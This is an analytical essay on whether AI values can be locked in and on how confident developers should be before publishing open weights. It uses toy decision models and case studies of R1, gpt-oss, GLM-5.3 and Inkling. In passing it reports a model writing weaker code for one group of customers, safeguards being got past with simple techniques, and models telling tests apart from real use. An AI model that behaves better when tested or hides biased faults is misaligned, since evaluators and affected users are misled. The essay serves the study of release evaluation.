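Nobody has ever passed on their values exactly, because children misunderstand them and successors reinterpret them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would remove this obstacle. Forethought's author page for Shulman dates the essay to 8 October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so it concerns hypothetical systems rather than today's open models.

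An AGI could store someone's values in far more detail than a written constitution can. Digital error correction could keep that record exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. An institution built on such systems might stay stable until a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate opposition ended it.

The copying step is easy to check. Stored at 16 bits per weight, R1 takes up about $1.07 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Suppose each stored bit has a probability $p$ of one in a million of having flipped. A single copy then contains about 10.7 million wrong bits. With three independent copies and a majority vote on every bit, an error survives only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

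$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

and leaves about 32 wrong bits in the whole file. With five copies, the expected number is about 0.0001.

Open weights are preserved in this way with almost no effort, because many people store the same file. But no institution acts on the values in that file, and nobody will have to run R1 in 2040.

A participant in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online discussion, objects that error correction doesn't carry over to every level at which a system operates. R1 illustrates this, since it answered most of the sensitive questions after Naseh and colleagues changed the prompt, although its weights were identical. A system's values may also be mixed in with everything else it has learned, so further learning could change them. Freezing the system prevents that but lets it become outdated. A further objection is that no central authority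 has ever had much control over culture, and competing groups may move on even if perfect copies of old values survive. These are good reasons to doubt that the original values would keep their influence, but not to expect the file to disappear.

### What remains of shard theory's optimism

Shard theory gives grounds for hope because, if crude rewards are enough to give people decent values, training might do the same for an AI. But nearly all decent adults live among people who go on correcting them. Let $D$ be the share of adults who behave decently, $s$ the share who would do so unaided, and $c$ the share of the others whom social correction keeps in line. Then

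$$D = s + (1-s)c, \qquad s = \frac{D-c}{1-c}$$

Suppose $D$ is 95%. If correction achieves nothing, 95% of adults would be decent on their own. If it keeps half of the others in line, 90% would be, and if it keeps nine in ten in line, only 50% would be. $D$ is the same in all three cases, so seeing mostly decent adults can't show how much their upbringing achieved alone.

Nobody has measured $c$, and the evidence on adults is mixed. Strangers stop sharing within a few rounds when nobody can punish them, which suggests that $c$ is high, at least when money is at stake. But people who roll a die in private mostly don't lie about the result, and most attitudes look settled in repeated surveys, which suggests that $c$ is lower. If adult values are as settled as they look, human upbringing remains fairly good evidence that training can produce lasting decency.

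Byrnes would discount that evidence for a different reason. He attributes people's pride in following rules to Approval Reward, which responds to thoughts as well as acts. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he would expect the robot to learn only a desire "to be noticed following the rules". On this view, even if human adults have settled values, we can learn little from a child's upbringing about an AI that lacks such a reward. It is less clear whether this applies to language models, since they learn from text written by people who have Approval Reward.

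Social correction is arguably a kind of training, which a developer could supply in advance by simulating critics and awkward situations. This should help with the faults the developer thinks of. But friends and colleagues also respond to situations that nobody foresaw, and a developer can imitate this after release only if it still controls the model. The case for optimism is therefore stronger for hosted models, which their owners can keep correcting, than for published weights.

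### Institutions as well as inner values

In Hadfield's account, groups settle what is acceptable through conversation, custom and courts, and these processes shape individual judgment. She doubts that human decency depends mainly on what is in individuals' heads. In her example, a robot trained to carry boxes across a room knocks over a vase that wasn't there in training. A worker rewarded in the same way, with a dollar a box, walks round the vase because he can imagine how his employer, a court and his neighbours would judge the damage. Hadfield wants AI systems that can predict a community's judgments in this way. Training can give a system a model of current norms, but she argues that it would still need "sensors" to follow changes in them.

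Open-weight models could accommodate part of this. Hadfield proposes digital institutions, such as online services that tell an AI system how a community currently classifies an act. A downloaded model could consult one and change its behaviour without any change to its weights. But the operator would have to connect the model to the service, and someone running R1 at home could choose not to. *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield worked on, also suggests that current models are poor at working out which behaviour a community actually enforces.

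R1 raises a more basic problem, because its political answers already agree with an institution, the Chinese state. Hadfield defines alignment relative to a particular community, but students in Lhasa and Massachusetts can use the same published model. She says she is describing how norms work, as a behavioural scientist, and leaves it to human institutions to decide whether AI systems should help change those norms.

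At the same talk, a questioner worried that institutions that rely on AI would drift away from what people want. Hadfield replied that AI can be aligned with institutions without being allowed to take part in them, and suggested bringing juries of ordinary citizens into the alignment process. If a jury rejected R1's treatment of Tibetan customers, the owner of a hosted model could act on the verdict for every user. With the published weights, thousands of separate operators could each ignore the verdict unless a regulator had power over them.

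## How right must the values be before the weights are published?

A developer can still apply a jury's verdict to every copy of an open-weight model before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional, since a company can publish the weights of a hosted model later but can't withdraw weights it has published. A developer should therefore want more confidence in a model's values before publishing its weights than before hosting it. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s, and a small calculation shows how large the difference in confidence could be.

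### Decisions that can't be undone

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area, for example by flooding a valley for a dam, without knowing how much people will value the valley in future. If it leaves the valley alone this year, it can still build next year, but it can't restore a flooded valley. A government that builds whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs ignores the option to wait, learn more and then decide. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this option counts against building now, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

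The argument depends on learning something during the wait. If nothing new will come to light, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that better information doesn't always favour holding back. For example, a company that will learn next year which model to run may buy more computers this year, because it will be able to put them to better use. Suppose someone chooses how much to commit now, $x$, and makes a second choice after learning more. Let $J(x, \pi)$ be the best result available at the second choice, where $\pi$ is the probability the person then assigns to some event. Better information spreads the possible values of $\pi$ further apart, towards 0 and 1. The effect on the first choice depends on the slope $\partial J/\partial x$, which is the later gain from having committed slightly more. If this slope is a concave function of $\pi$ (one that bends downwards),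 spreading out $\pi$ lowers the slope's average, and the person should commit less now. If it is convex, the person should commit more, and if it is neither, there is no general rule.

Publishing weights, like flooding the valley, is a yes-or-no choice that nobody can reverse. But the government can study the valley before flooding it, whereas outsiders found some of R1's faults because they had the weights. If a fault can be found only after publication, the developer learns nothing about it by waiting, and the irreversibility effect does not apply to that fault. Most faults can probably be found before publication. Users of a hosted model noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and a developer can also give auditors the weights in private.

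### A toy model

All the numbers in this model are invented. A developer has trained a model that people will use for $T$ months. If its values are sound, it brings a benefit $b$ each month. If they are bad, it does harm $c$ each month. The developer thinks the values are bad with probability $p$. Publishing the weights is better than doing nothing if

$$(1-p)\,bT > p\,cT, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

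If the developer hosts the model instead and withdraws a faulty one after $d$ months, the harm lasts only that long, so hosting is better than doing nothing if

$$(1-p)\,bT > p\,cd, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{bT}{bT+cd}$$

With $b = 1$, $c = 9$, $T = 36$ and $d = 1$, the limit is 10% for open weights and 80% for the hosted model. The hosted limit is higher because the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that thinks its model is probably faulty would still do better to fix it first, so the 80% is not a recommendation.

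The limits depend heavily on how harmful bad values are and how quickly someone notices them. The table keeps $b = 1$ and $T = 36$.

| Monthly harm $c$ | Open weights | Hosted, withdrawn after 8 months | Hosted, withdrawn after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| 99 | 1% | 4% | 27% |

It took about eight months for people to discover that R1 wrote weaker code for certain customers. If nobody ever finds a fault, $d$ equals $T$, and the hosted model's values need to be as likely to be right as the open model's.

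Corrections by the people who hold copies raise the limit for open weights, but not by much. If they correct half of the faulty use at once, the monthly harm falls from 9 to 4.5 and the limit rises from 10% to about 18%. To reach the hosted model's 80%, they would have to correct about 97% of the faulty use at once.

In the model, values are either sound or bad, and use stays constant for three years. Actual use declines over time, as in the earlier estimate of exposure. If benefits and harms decline together, this hardly changes the limit for open weights, but it does change the total amount at stake.

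### What a test is worth

Suppose the developer can spend three months on a test that catches 60% of bad values and never rejects a sound model. Nobody uses the model in the meantime, and it becomes obsolete in month 36 either way. Publishing at once has an expected value of

$$36(1-p) - 324p$$

and testing first has an expected value of

$$33(1-p) - 0.4 \times 297p \approx 33(1-p) - 119p$$

Testing is better when $p$ exceeds about 1.4%.

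At $p = 5\%$, well within the 10% limit, publishing at once is worth 18 units, so a developer that compared it only with doing nothing would publish. But testing first is worth 25.4, which illustrates the irreversibility effect. A three-month wait that taught the developer nothing would reduce the value to 16.5, so the delay itself reduces the value by 1.5 units and the information adds 8.9. Arrow and Fisher called the value of such information quasi-option value.

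Testing also lets the developer start out less certain that the model's values are good. If the chance of bad values is 10% before testing, it falls to 4.3% once the model passes. If the chance is about 22% before testing, a pass lowers it to the 10% limit.

Real tests also reject sound models. If this one wrongly rejected 10% of them, and the developer then abandoned those models, testing would be worthwhile only when $p$ exceeded about 3%. Researchers who study testing would have to supply real figures for all of these quantities. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how much information their evaluations give a regulator and how burdensome they are, so that regulators can choose the least burdensome of equally effective ones.

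The developer can also host the model during the three months of testing. If hosting brings the same monthly benefit as open release, delaying the release of a sound model loses nothing, while hosting a faulty one does 27 units of harm. At $p = 5\%$, this plan is worth 26.9 units, slightly more than testing privately. Above $p = 10\%$, the expected harm from hosting outweighs the benefit, and the developer should finish testing before anyone uses the model.

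### When many developers can publish

This section has so far considered only one developer's decision. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what happens when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it is good. If their errors are independent, the action happens too often, because it happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it. They called this the unilateralist's curse and proposed that each person give weight to what the others would decide, for instance by acting only if most of the group would.

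If ten developers each have a flawed model, and each wrongly passes it 5% of the time, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

To keep that chance at 5%, each developer could wrongly pass only about 0.5% of flawed models. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same public test, they would tend to miss the same faults, so flawed models would be published less often, but several at a time.

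Developers already differ in how much they test. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same researchers, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, write that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

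The unilateralist's curse is worse for dangerous abilities than for bad values. If nine developers hold back a model that can design a weapon and a tenth publishes one, the nine have prevented little harm. But if one developer in ten publishes a model that writes faulty code for Tibetan customers, people who use the other nine developers' models are still protected. The flawed model does more damage if many other models are built from it. Following the majority can also lead to bad values, because developers in one country may share a slant that none of them considers an error.

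### Compared with what?

Some people think the developer's standard should be much lower than these limits, because users already have flawed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older technologies already pose. They found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of misuse. Bengio and colleagues reported that by January 2025 there was a high-level consensus on judging openness by marginal risk.

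*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out for assessing marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues wrote them for misuse, but they also work for R1's weaker code. The threat is that a Tibetan customer's software has more security holes than someone else's. The existing risk is the number of holes in the code this customer would get from another model or a human programmer. Existing defences include code review and programs that scan for vulnerabilities. The marginal risk is the increase that remains after those defences, and the fifth step is to ask how hard it would be to defend against. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, which are large here because the published effect rests on few answers per customer.

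In the toy model, suppose the AI that people would otherwise use does harm of 6 a month. Replacing it with a sound model then gains 7 a month, and replacing it with a bad one loses 3, so the highest acceptable chance that the new model is bad rises from 10% to 70%. Someone who can offer a likely improvement on a bad model should therefore accept more doubt than someone whose model would replace good ones.

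However, the comparison has to cover values, because a model that adds no new ability to attack computers may still add a new slant. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a baseline that moves, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can add up. If each new model were 10% worse than the last, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as bad as the starting point.

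### Weak models and lost time

Tse and colleagues limit their framework to frontier models and recommend only light measures for releases well below the frontier. This is sensible for dangerous abilities, because a weak model can't do much. But value errors depend less on ability than on how people use the model, and the most downloaded open models are small. In the toy model, having more users multiplies benefit and harm equally, so the limit on $p$ stays the same. The limit is higher for a weak model if nobody relies on it for anything important. But if people use it to screen job applications, it needs about as much checking as a large model doing the same work.

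Waiting also delays the benefits users would get from a good model. The industry's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late. The letter also argues that closed models are not inherently safe. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its servers, which supports part of this argument.

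Delay matters more for an AI model that will soon be out of date. If the useful life in the toy model is six months instead of 36, the three-month test takes up half of it, and testing is better than publishing at once only when $p$ exceeds about 6.5%. That is a good reason to make tests quick but a weaker reason to skip them, because a developer can host the model during testing and give defenders and researchers access first.

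### Values can't be proved right

No test can establish that a model's values are sound, so a critic might say that any standard of confidence is either arbitrary or impossible to meet. The limits in the toy model require only a low enough probability. With $p$ as the probability before a test and $p'$ as the probability after the model passes, a test that catches a share $q$ of bad values and never rejects sound ones changes the odds by

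$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Passing an independent test with $q = 0.6$ multiplies the odds of bad values by 0.4, so passing three would reduce a 30% chance to about 2.7%.

Independence matters most here, because a fault that nobody thought to look for passes every test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has bad values, and a quarter of that chance comes from faults the developer's tests can't detect. If the tests catch every other fault and the model passes, the chance of bad values is still $0.05/0.85$, or about 5.9%, and repeating the tests won't reduce it. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which would let a model behave better in the test.

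Testing can put an upper limit on how often a model fails on the kind of prompts tested. If 3,000 varied prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is very probably below one in 1,000. At 1 million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 bad answers. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, so thousands of clean answers about English literature give no information about code for customers in Tibet.

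So the objection is right that a developer can't get $p$ to zero, and it weakens the case for publishing when $c$ is enormous. For most values, a developer can probably reduce the doubt enough to publish, if it tests them at all.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were unusually demanding because the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. It then compared the results with those of other models.

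Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological abilities available in open models. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release it.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this testing answered two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most of the biology evaluations, another open model already scored about as well. Neither question concerns how the model treats people who use it as intended. If R1 had gotten the same results on these tests, they would have given no reason to hold back a model that writes weaker code for Tibetan customers.

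The method is still useful for checking values, because OpenAI tested versions of the model that other people might make, as well as the model it had trained. A developer could likewise test a model's values after ordinary changes, such as compression or fine-tuning on harmless business data.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company did this to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access first, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard, in *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified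 such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia is Z.AI's partner in the framework described below.

According to The Standard, Z.AI added protections that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A person running the weights at home can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training comes with the weights, but people can remove it. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later got past the safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

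The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on 16 benchmarks of coding, computer security, office work and difficult exam questions, none of which tests values. According to the page, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. The new post-training could also have changed the model's values. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its post-training methods change materially.

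A short delay for testing can be well worth it even if the test is poor. In the toy model, with a 5% chance of bad values, a two-week delay would be justified even if the tests caught bad values only 2% of the time when they were present. Z.AI spent its two weeks on cybersecurity, but it could have tested the model's values in the same period.

### Thinking Machines and the conduct of Inkling

Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, at the same time but withheld its weights until after testing. Two weeks later, the company wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it wants to widen access in steps, from a limited group of users to everyone, then perhaps releasing the weights, and to take each step only when the evidence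 supports it. One step is hosted fine-tuning, where customers can adapt the model to their own data but the company can still monitor use and revoke access.

Its tests came closer to measuring values than OpenAI's or Z.AI's. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's written rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities. The company's own tests, in 17 languages, also paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, which can show whether the model refuses too much.

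Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A model can meet this marginal standard and still have a fault that the existing models share. Inkling could plausibly have such a fault, because the final phase of its training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company describes no tests for political slant or for worse work for particular groups of customers.

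The company admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what should stop the process. The toy model gives at least a partial answer on uncertainty. A step the company can reverse needs much less evidence than the final one.

### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues account for the irreversibility of release in their framework for frontier open-weight models. They ask who could use the model, in what settings, with what abilities, and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because developers can't monitor or restrict how open weights are used. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green-zone models, should restrict access to yellow-zone models or release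 them in stages, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

This resembles the gap between 10% and 80% in the toy model, but the framework's thresholds concern abilities. It adopts red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control from an earlier document. It mentions biases as a possible source of harm, but doesn't specify how much bias, or how much doubt about a model's values, should stop a release. It also leaves loss of control out of its own list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A model with R1's faults and ordinary abilities could presumably fall in the green zone.

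Most developers do less than any of these companies. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### What a check of values would contain

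Checking a model's values starts with a written account of how the model should behave, like the one Thinking Machines had, so that testers can compare the answers with it. People outside the company, ideally from several countries, should help judge the answers, because DeepSeek on its own would probably have approved R1's answers about Taiwan. When careful judges disagree about a political question, they can still check whether an answer gives the facts and says that the question is disputed.

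The core of the check would be comparisons. Testers give the model the same task many times and change only who is asking, whom the work is for or which language the request is in. The number of answers needed for each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates for the two groups, and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ set how rarely the test should raise a false alarm and how rarely it should miss a real difference. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), finding a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported in R1's code (19% against 27.2%) takes about 410 answers per group. With 120 groups to compare, the test has to be stricter, or some groups will look different by chance, and the number rises to about 1,000. The whole comparison would then need about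 121,000 answers. That is a small expense for a company that can train a frontier model. Answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the testers should use hundreds of different tasks.

These comparisons catch only the effects of what testers think to vary. To find other differences, outside auditors need freedom to explore the model, and preferably access to its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques for open models, along with careful choice of training data. The institute is concerned with worst-case misuse, but access to the weights would also let auditors check a model's activations for signs of a false answer.

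The developer should run the same tests on altered copies of the model, since Perplexity's repair of R1 partly failed after compression. By early September 2026, Hugging Face listed 37 quantised (compressed) versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones. Before release, a developer could test the model in the common compression formats, in a few copies fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, and with a range of system prompts, including none.

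The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop publication. After an expensive training run, with competitors about to publish, a developer can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result. A rule such as "no group of customers gets vulnerable code more than three percentage points more often than another" would be crude, but outsiders could check whether the developer followed it. Detecting a gap that small would take more answers, roughly 2,800 per group for a single comparison.

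The last part of the check is a period of hosted use, in which the developer watches for complaints and can still withdraw the model. OpenAI caught GPT-4o's flattery this way. Hosted use is much less likely to reveal a fault like R1's weaker code, especially in a period as short as Z.AI's two weeks, because users could notice the fault only by comparing their results with other people's.
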